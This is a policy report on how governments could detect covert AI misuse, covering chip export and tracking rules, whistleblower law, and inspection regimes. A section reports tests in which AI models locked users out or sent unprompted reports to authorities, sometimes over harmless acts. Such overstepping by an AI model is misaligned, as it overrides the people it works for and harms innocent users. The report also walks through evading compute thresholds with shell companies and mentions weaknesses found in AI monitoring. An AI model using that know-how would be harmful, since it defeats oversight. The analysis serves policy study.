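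The rule is still mainly about licences, and a seller can comply by refusing an order without telling anyone why. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The rule requires regular reports only for these exempt sales. Each month, the seller must send the bureau a list of the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. These reports would show the government who first received the chips, but not what anyone did with them.

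Companies that make and package chips must also carry out checks under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 2026 rule makes this harder to show when the chip's designer is based in certain countries.

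It is uncertain whether the bureau has the authority to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. The bureau now says its rules have forbidden such services to Chinese companies since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

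The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority to regulate remote access, issue licences and impose penalties, so any duty to report suspicious customers would probably have to come from later regulations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also contains provisions on remote access, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

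### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip seller normally doesn't know where its chips go after delivery. The Chip Security Act, which is due to go into the same defence bill, would require chip manufacturers to share credible information that somebody may have diverted chips to a restricted buyer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would also direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting diversion.

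The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which accepts several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Another method is for the chip to exchange signals with a server at a known location. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

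Lawmakers or Commerce would have to decide what counts as credible information. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or its owner may have switched it off for repairs. If manufacturers had to report every unresponsive chip, Commerce would receive many false alarms, but if they could wait for proof, the chip might already be in use elsewhere by the time they reported it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The company's representatives put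 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. Eastland reports that the company announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This suggests that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but not that it would still work if an owner tampered with the software.

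Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed has agreed to include the Chip Security Act, with few changes, in the defence bill. Congress still has to pass the bill.

### One project split among six providers

Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to secretly train a model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶. With chips like those in the earlier example, the training would take 24,000 chips about 145 days.

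The developer sets up six shell companies, and each rents 4,000 chips from a different provider. Each order comes to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. At $2 per chip per hour it costs about $28 million, which could easily be the budget of an ordinary AI firm. The providers might see the following:

| Record | What one provider sees | What the six sets of records could show together |
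|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 2 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above it |
| Ownership | A registered company with a named owner | The same person, or the same agent, behind several companies |
| Payment | Invoices paid on time | Money from a common source |
| Dates and equipment | An order for 4,000 chips for 145 days | Six matching orders that start and end together |
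| Network traffic | Steady, encrypted traffic with an outside address | Traffic among the six clusters |

No single record is enough to link orders to the same developer. If providers received 300 orders of this size each year, spread evenly, about 860 pairs of orders would start in the same week by chance. Shared ownership would be a much stronger clue than timing, but a careful developer would hide it by using a different front man and bank account for each company.

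Network traffic is harder to disguise, because six clusters training one model together have to exchange updates. The developer could route the traffic through intermediaries, but its volume and timing might still match across clusters. It could instead rent all 24,000 chips from one provider at a time, for 24 days each. This would avoid the exchange and much of the difficulty of training in distant places at once. The developer would need to move the partly trained model only five times, as a file that could easily go unnoticed in a cloud company's normal traffic. Each provider would still see only a fifth of the threshold, but an order for 24,000 chips would attract more attention than one for 4,000.

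A lower threshold also makes it harder to split orders. To keep each order below the 760-chip limit in the remote-access rule, the developer would need 32 providers instead of six. That rule also counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This may not cover data centres with different owners that only the customer has connected. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training a model for somebody else. But if the shell companies hide their real owner well enough, neither the low limit nor the linking rule will apply.

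### What it would cost to pool the records

Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to catch customers who split their orders, but noted that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They wanted the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

The commercial risk is substantial because a rival who saw an order for thousands of chips could estimate when a company will train its next model and how much it can afford to spend. Several large cloud companies also develop AI, so they would be learning about their direct competitors. The records for identity checks would also include directors' home addresses and dates of birth, which thieves could use. Heim and colleagues think the privacy problem is manageable because the rules would cover few customers, most of them companies, and privacy law generally protects companies' information less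 than individuals'.

Providers could send the records to a public authority instead of sharing them with each other. The authority could tell a provider only that an order needed a closer look. Providers could also replace each owner's identity number with a scrambled code, so the authority could match two orders without learning the names behind all the others. Matching these codes would protect innocent customers well, but it would find only owners who use the same identity twice. To catch the careful developer in the example, the authority would also need the records of dates and network traffic, which reveal more commercial information and produce more false matches. It would make sense to collect these only for orders above a certain size.

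### The industry's other objections

Checking customers could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expected a much smaller burden for cloud companies, because their proposed threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. That reasoning works well for a scheme aimed at frontier training, but less well for a rule that starts at 760 chips and requires sellers to check the owners of their customers' customers.

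American companies may also lose foreign business. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies because it could reduce American providers' market share and lead China to rely on its own technology. They preferred supervised renting, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but can't recall a chip it has sold. When a customer leaves for a foreign provider, American providers also lose access to evidence of what that customer does.

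Heim and colleagues concluded that the rules would have to be international, or AI work would move to countries with less oversight. The bureau is trying to achieve something similar by pressure, and has said it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Some companies are already turning business away. According to ABP Live's summary of CNBC reporting, Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

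Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer, because customers trust cloud companies to keep valuable code and data private. Egan and Heim reply that providers can run the scheme with business records they already have. Those records are enough to measure compute and check identities, but to find out whether a properly identified customer is running a stolen model or designing a weapon, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, confidential computing could let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as whether they ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Even then, customers would have to agree to supply the proof, and someone hiding misuse would do so only if the provider could refuse service without it.

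## What leads employees and other individuals to raise an alarm?

When an executive orders an engineer to misuse the company's own model, the engineer and a few colleagues may be the only witnesses. Outsiders see very little, because the company's leaders decide what goes into its incident reports and someone with administrator access can run a model without keeping logs. If the company owns its data centre, there is also no cloud provider to ask.

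*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, and that employees disclose the rest only in exceptional circumstances. In its analysis of an early version of SB 53, the California Senate Judiciary Committee similarly argued for protecting insiders because the models are complex and opaque, and regulators do little to oversee their development.

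There may also be fewer witnesses in future. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could take over much of that work. An executive could then use AI agents without telling as many employees about the plan.

### Who uncovers hidden fraud

The best evidence on whether insiders speak up comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees revealed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, 7%.

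Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The American government pays for a lot of health care, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed after speaking up.

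The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and many of the others from customers and suppliers. Employers generally want to hear that someone is stealing from them, but an employee who reports the chief executive's own scheme can expect a much less welcoming response.

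Both studies count only detected frauds. Suppose there are 100 frauds with many witnesses and 100 known to only one or two people. Tips expose 40 of the first group and none of the second, while audits expose 10 of each. Tips then account for two thirds of detected cases, even though they expose none of the frauds known to only one or two people. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate is based on former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. These companies came under much closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed.

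The studies are therefore good evidence that insiders reveal things auditors miss, but weak evidence that they would reveal most covert misuse of AI. A secret project run by a small team would be more like the second group of frauds.

### How the law can change the choice to speak

Lawmakers can protect employees who report from retaliation, pay them, or punish those who stay silent. Suppose an engineer believes that speaking up carries a 50% chance of losing a job, and that this would cost $1 million in pay and career prospects. The following figures are illustrative:

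| Legal tool | Assumption | Expected cost of speaking, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% chance of losing $1 million | $500,000 |
| Protection | 40% chance of winning back the whole loss in court | $300,000 |
| Reward | 10% chance of receiving 20% of a $10 million penalty | $300,000 |
| Duty to report | 5% chance of a $50,000 fine for silence | $497,500 |
| Protection and reward | Both of the above | $100,000 |

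The engineer will report only if conscience outweighs what they still stand to lose. The fine adds almost no incentive because the authority will rarely discover that a particular person knew and kept quiet. A legal duty may still help in ways the table leaves out. Some people will obey the law even if nobody is likely to catch them, and an employee can tell angry colleagues that the law required the report.

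### Protection from retaliation

California's SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute, as published by FindLaw, bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop these employees from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from retaliating if they do. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

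If a covered employee sues and shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it, which helps when an executive is the suspect, although the people who do receive it may still be the executive's friends.

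The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. It is unclear which employees the law covers, and it excludes contractors, though frontier companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they meet the stricter standard of reasonable cause. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large frontier developer.

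The definition of a catastrophic risk is a bigger problem in cases of covert misuse. It sets a high threshold of deaths or damage and covers only certain kinds of incident. Expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction is included, but a cyberattack is included only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An engineer therefore can't rely on this part of the law if an executive orders a model to attack a power grid, however many people might die.

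California's older whistleblower law may help, because it protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, and hacking a power grid is a crime. That still leaves a gap in protection for employees who report uses that are dangerous but not clearly illegal. The two sets of lawyers who have analysed SB 53 also disagree about compensation. Two whistleblower lawyers complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that SB 53 doesn't explicitly let whistleblowers recover economic losses or damages for distress, while the Institute for Law & AI thinks a successful lawsuit would bring damages. Until a court decides, an engineer can't know how much of the $1 million SB 53 would restore.

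The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider group, including contractors, volunteers, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. Authorities must generally tell a whistleblower within three months what they have done about a report. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act, and the Directive has protected people who report such breaches since August 2026. But the Directive only covers reports of breaches of EU law, so an employee who warns of a danger that involves no such breach may have no protection.

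The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. A whistleblower who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double back pay and legal costs, and no contract could waive these rights.

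The bill would also protect people outside AI companies. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays for work, so it could cover a billing clerk at a cloud company or a warehouse worker at a chip distributor, neither of whom SB 53 protects. This matters for a general reporting duty because these employees may have the evidence and would risk their jobs by reporting it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages disclosures. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*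 (2026).

### New York asks for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to tell the state about "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the office could already act on these complaints under laws on data security and hacking, and from January 2027 under the RAISE Act as well. A tip about an executive who orders a cyberattack would therefore be useful to New York, even though the conduct doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

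The call for tips created no new protection for people who answer it, so they depend on existing law. New York's law is fairly generous. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

Other states have asked for less. After the Hugging Face breach, attorneys general from 15 states sent OpenAI a letter asking it, among other things, to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter gives OpenAI's employees no new legal rights.

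Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified publicly to the New York City Council on 5 October that the companies had a reckless culture, according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). All had recently left their jobs, which is consistent with it being safer to speak after leaving. A complaint about culture is also easier to make than a report of a particular secret project, because it reveals less confidential information and names nobody.

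### Paying for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. It has paid more than $2 billion since the programme began in 2011. The large difference between health care and other industries in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study suggests that such payments work, though the industries also differ in other ways.

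Rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An insider might wait for the harm and the expected fine to grow before reporting, so the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

Lawmakers have proposed similar payments for AI. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give people who report export-control violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. This could work well against chip smuggling, where several intermediaries know about a shipment and a large company may be able to pay the fine. New York City is considering a bill that would let people who complain about violations of the city's AI rules receive 25% of the money recovered, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*.

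But a share of a fine is worth little if the fine is small or nobody can collect it. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation wouldn't reach the SEC's threshold. A thief who runs stolen weights from a hostile country will pay nothing. A fixed payment from public funds would suit these cases better. The US State Department already offers up to $10 million for information on certain foreign cyberattacks.

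### A duty on individuals

Few laws make ordinary people report crimes. In the United States, courts have held that someone who knows about a serious crime and doesn't report it is guilty of the federal offence of misprision only if they also take an active step to conceal it. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, by contrast, anyone who fails without a reasonable excuse to disclose information that they know might help prevent a terrorist attack can go to prison for up to ten years. A British bank employee who suspects money laundering must report it, normally to a nominated officer inside the bank, or risk up to five years in prison.

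Having employees report to a nominated officer is useful because junior employees don't have to work out which authority to call. But this arrangement fails if the officer answers to the people under suspicion, so a duty aimed at misuse by leaders would have to let employees satisfy it by reporting directly to the authority.

A harder problem arises when the best witness took part in the misuse. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court considered a law that required professional gamblers to register with the tax authorities and pay a special tax. Gambling was illegal almost everywhere, and prosecutors could see the registrations. The Court held that the government couldn't punish gamblers for not complying if they properly invoked their Fifth Amendment privilege.

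The Court reached the opposite result in *California v. Byers* (1971). It voted five to four to uphold a California law that required drivers involved in accidents to stop and leave their names and addresses. Four of the justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers, not to a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities", and that most accidents don't lead to criminal charges.

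A duty to report AI misuse would resemble Marchetti's case if it applied only to people who use a model for forbidden purposes, and would be closer to Byers's if it required all staff to report accidents and security failures. Even then, the privilege against self-incrimination would be a serious obstacle for anyone who took part, because an engineer would have to describe the misuse itself, whereas Byers had to give only a name and address.

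One solution is to promise that prosecutors won't use a report, or evidence they find because of it, against the person who made it. The Justice Department goes further with price-fixing cartels, offering immunity to the first member that confesses and meets certain conditions. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. A similar offer could divide a small group that is secretly misusing a model, though the public might object if an important participant escaped punishment.

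Companies don't have the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that person. American lawmakers can therefore impose much broader reporting duties on companies than on individuals. This is one reason to put the legal duty on the company and rely mainly on protecting and rewarding employees who report misuse, but that approach doesn't help much when the company's leaders are hiding the misuse.

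### Citizens as inspectors

Arms-control experts have proposed extending this responsibility to everyone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, called the idea "societal verification". In a 1993 book on a world without nuclear weapons, he proposed that a disarmament treaty require every country to give its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Inspectors can visit only the sites they suspect, but a secret weapons programme needs scientists, builders and drivers, any of whom could report it.

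The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence against relying on insiders to raise an alarm. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. A Soviet citizen who reported the programme risked prison, and many staff knew only about their own part of the work.

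Whistleblowers face danger in more open countries too. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the treaty that would have prohibited the weapons, but his case shows that a government may treat such a disclosure as treason even if other countries consider it a public service.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. A secret AI project would probably need far fewer people than the Soviet programme did, so there would be fewer potential defectors. If a treaty depended heavily on citizens' reports, countries whose citizens could speak freely would reveal more of their violations than closed ones. Inspectors could still use these reports to decide where to look, but a lack of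 reports from a closed country would be very poor evidence that it was complying.

### Should AI systems report misuse?

An AI model is present whenever someone misuses it, so it could in principle report cases that no human sees. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, tools such as a command line or email, and an instruction to act boldly or take initiative. The model often locked users out of systems or sent evidence to the media and law enforcement. In one test it wrote to regulators about a fictional drug company that had falsified clinical trial data. Anthropic hadn't designed the model to do this, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

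*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested models from several companies in staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions told the model to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex or the model had other obvious things to do. A reporting system would need to be much less sensitive to details unrelated to the seriousness of the misconduct.

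Models can also misunderstand what counts as misconduct. In tests with Petri, Anthropic's 2025 tool for examining models' behaviour, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding to the familiar pattern of a whistleblowing story without judging whether anyone would be harmed. Such mistakes can reach real authorities, as when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

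Models would have the same problem with false alarms as companies, because real plotters are so rare. A human employee can ask a colleague about a suspicious document or wait for more evidence, but a model often has only what the user gives it. An attacker could exploit this by planting forged documents about a rival where the rival's AI system would read them.

Customers would also have less reason to trust the model with confidential work. A lawyer preparing a criminal defence has to discuss crimes in detail, and a company investigating its own misconduct needs to examine the evidence before deciding what to tell the authorities.

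The argument for letting models report is strongest when the misuser controls everyone else who could raise an alarm. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be acceptable in principle once Claude has tried other options. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

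A more cautious design would let the model refuse the request and alert a human reviewer, who could check the facts before contacting anyone outside. If the company's leaders were the ones misusing the model, the reviewer would have to be independent of them. But leaders who control the weights could retrain the model not to send alerts, or run a copy without the alert system. An employee would then have to notice the change and be willing to report it.

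## What can a central inspector find?

Inspectors can demand records without waiting for an employee to speak up, and a company that refuses can face legal penalties. These powers work well for checking whether a known company follows a known rule. Covert misuse is harder to find, because the inspector has to know where to look, and the people hiding it may control what the inspector sees.

### How an inspection works

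The most detailed American design is *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would leave most inspection to private firms, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license as "independent verification organizations".

Inspection begins with a list of companies. Developers the bill classes as "large" would have to register every year and name their offices, contacts and main owners. According to the sponsor's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Companies wouldn't have to list their data centres or the models they are training when they register, so an inspector would have to find that out later. A company that didn't register would owe $10,000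 a day, which is very little for a developer of this size, although the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply.

A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would then have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

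The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the report. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

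These inspections would examine a company's safeguards, not its individual users. The verifier would be very unlikely to find the person in the earlier example who splits a weapons project across false accounts. But it could open a dozen false accounts of its own, split a harmless imitation of such a project among them, and see whether the company noticed.

### Inspection laws and bills

The European Commission has had inspection powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article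 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for failing to report an incident.

None of these three articles gives the Commission the right to enter a developer's offices. In price-fixing investigations, the Commission can arrive unannounced and copy a company's files, but under the AI Act's rules on models it has to send a request with a deadline, which gives a dishonest developer time to prepare.

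Illinois has chosen private auditors. Its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a developer's published safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of all large developers. This audit is a much weaker check than the verifier's assessment, because the auditor asks whether the company followed its own framework, while the verifier asks whether the framework is good enough. A company with a vague framework could pass the audit easily. The auditor's report would also go to the company first, and the government would receive a redacted copy.

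Two Californian bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries, which would have given companies a reason to accept inspection voluntarily. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and that people could report an auditor's misconduct to that agency.

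Senate negotiators considered imposing a duty of care on developers of the most capable models and letting the government block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge a block in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Under one option, the Secretary of Commerce could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the company, but the Secretary would still see only what the company chose to submit. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

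Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

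| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they examine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents and models | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the law's framework requirements, once a year | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier the developer hires; a separate annual auditor | Whether safeguards are adequate; whether the developer follows its framework | Bill, under revision |
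| Embedded evaluators | Independent researchers whom the company admits | Systems and practices agreed with the company | Voluntary, after short trials |

The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber. The July version would have blocked states, including Illinois, from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let state laws survive if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will almost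 certainly have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, by sending them questions through an interface. Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators would work in the developer's offices with about the same access as employees who do similar safety work.

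In March 2026, a member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

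The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would receive anything they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. The company could remove sensitive information from a report before publication, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a deletion affected their conclusions.

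Confidentiality is difficult to protect because evaluators working on site will see things by accident. The paper suggests vetting evaluators, supervising their work, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. It also argues that sensitive systems are easier to protect when evaluators visit in person than when they connect over the internet.

The proposal is mainly about AI agents that misbehave inside a company. It could also help with human misuse, because an evaluator who checks whether monitoring covers every agent may discover that an executive's agents are exempt. But the company decides whether to admit evaluators. They would take serious concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and as a last resort to the government, though the paper expects the government channel to develop later. If the company's leaders were hiding the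 misuse, they could steer the evaluators elsewhere or end the arrangement. A statutory right of access would at least make such obstruction illegal.

### Approval before training

A stricter regime would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that planned to use more than a certain amount of computation would first describe the model, its security measures and the abilities it expected the model to gain. The regulator would monitor the training and specify what the developer had to demonstrate. The developer would then run agreed experiments, and could release the model only if it passed.

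The report's historical example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The government sent out nearly all its drug inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

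Under a reporting law, a company that submits nothing may have nothing to report. But if every large training run needs permission, an unapproved run is illegal whatever its purpose, and the authority doesn't have to prove that anybody intended harm. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need approval, because only very large investments can produce dangerous ones. However, the first challenge it lists is that a firm might use a model without permission, for example internally, and one of its urgent recommendations is better research into tracking and detecting the use of compute. The scheme therefore depends on finding unapproved projects, which regulators can't yet fully do.

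According to the report, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the plane, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about a flight-control system involved in both crashes. An approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on, and a regulator that depends on the applicant's specialists may not know which questions to ask.

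### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only when these matched the test.

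In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's models without a proper explanation.

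The routine inspection failed because Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve. Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the same cars in normal use, but they could not make the company explain it. Regulators got the truth by withholding something the company needed.

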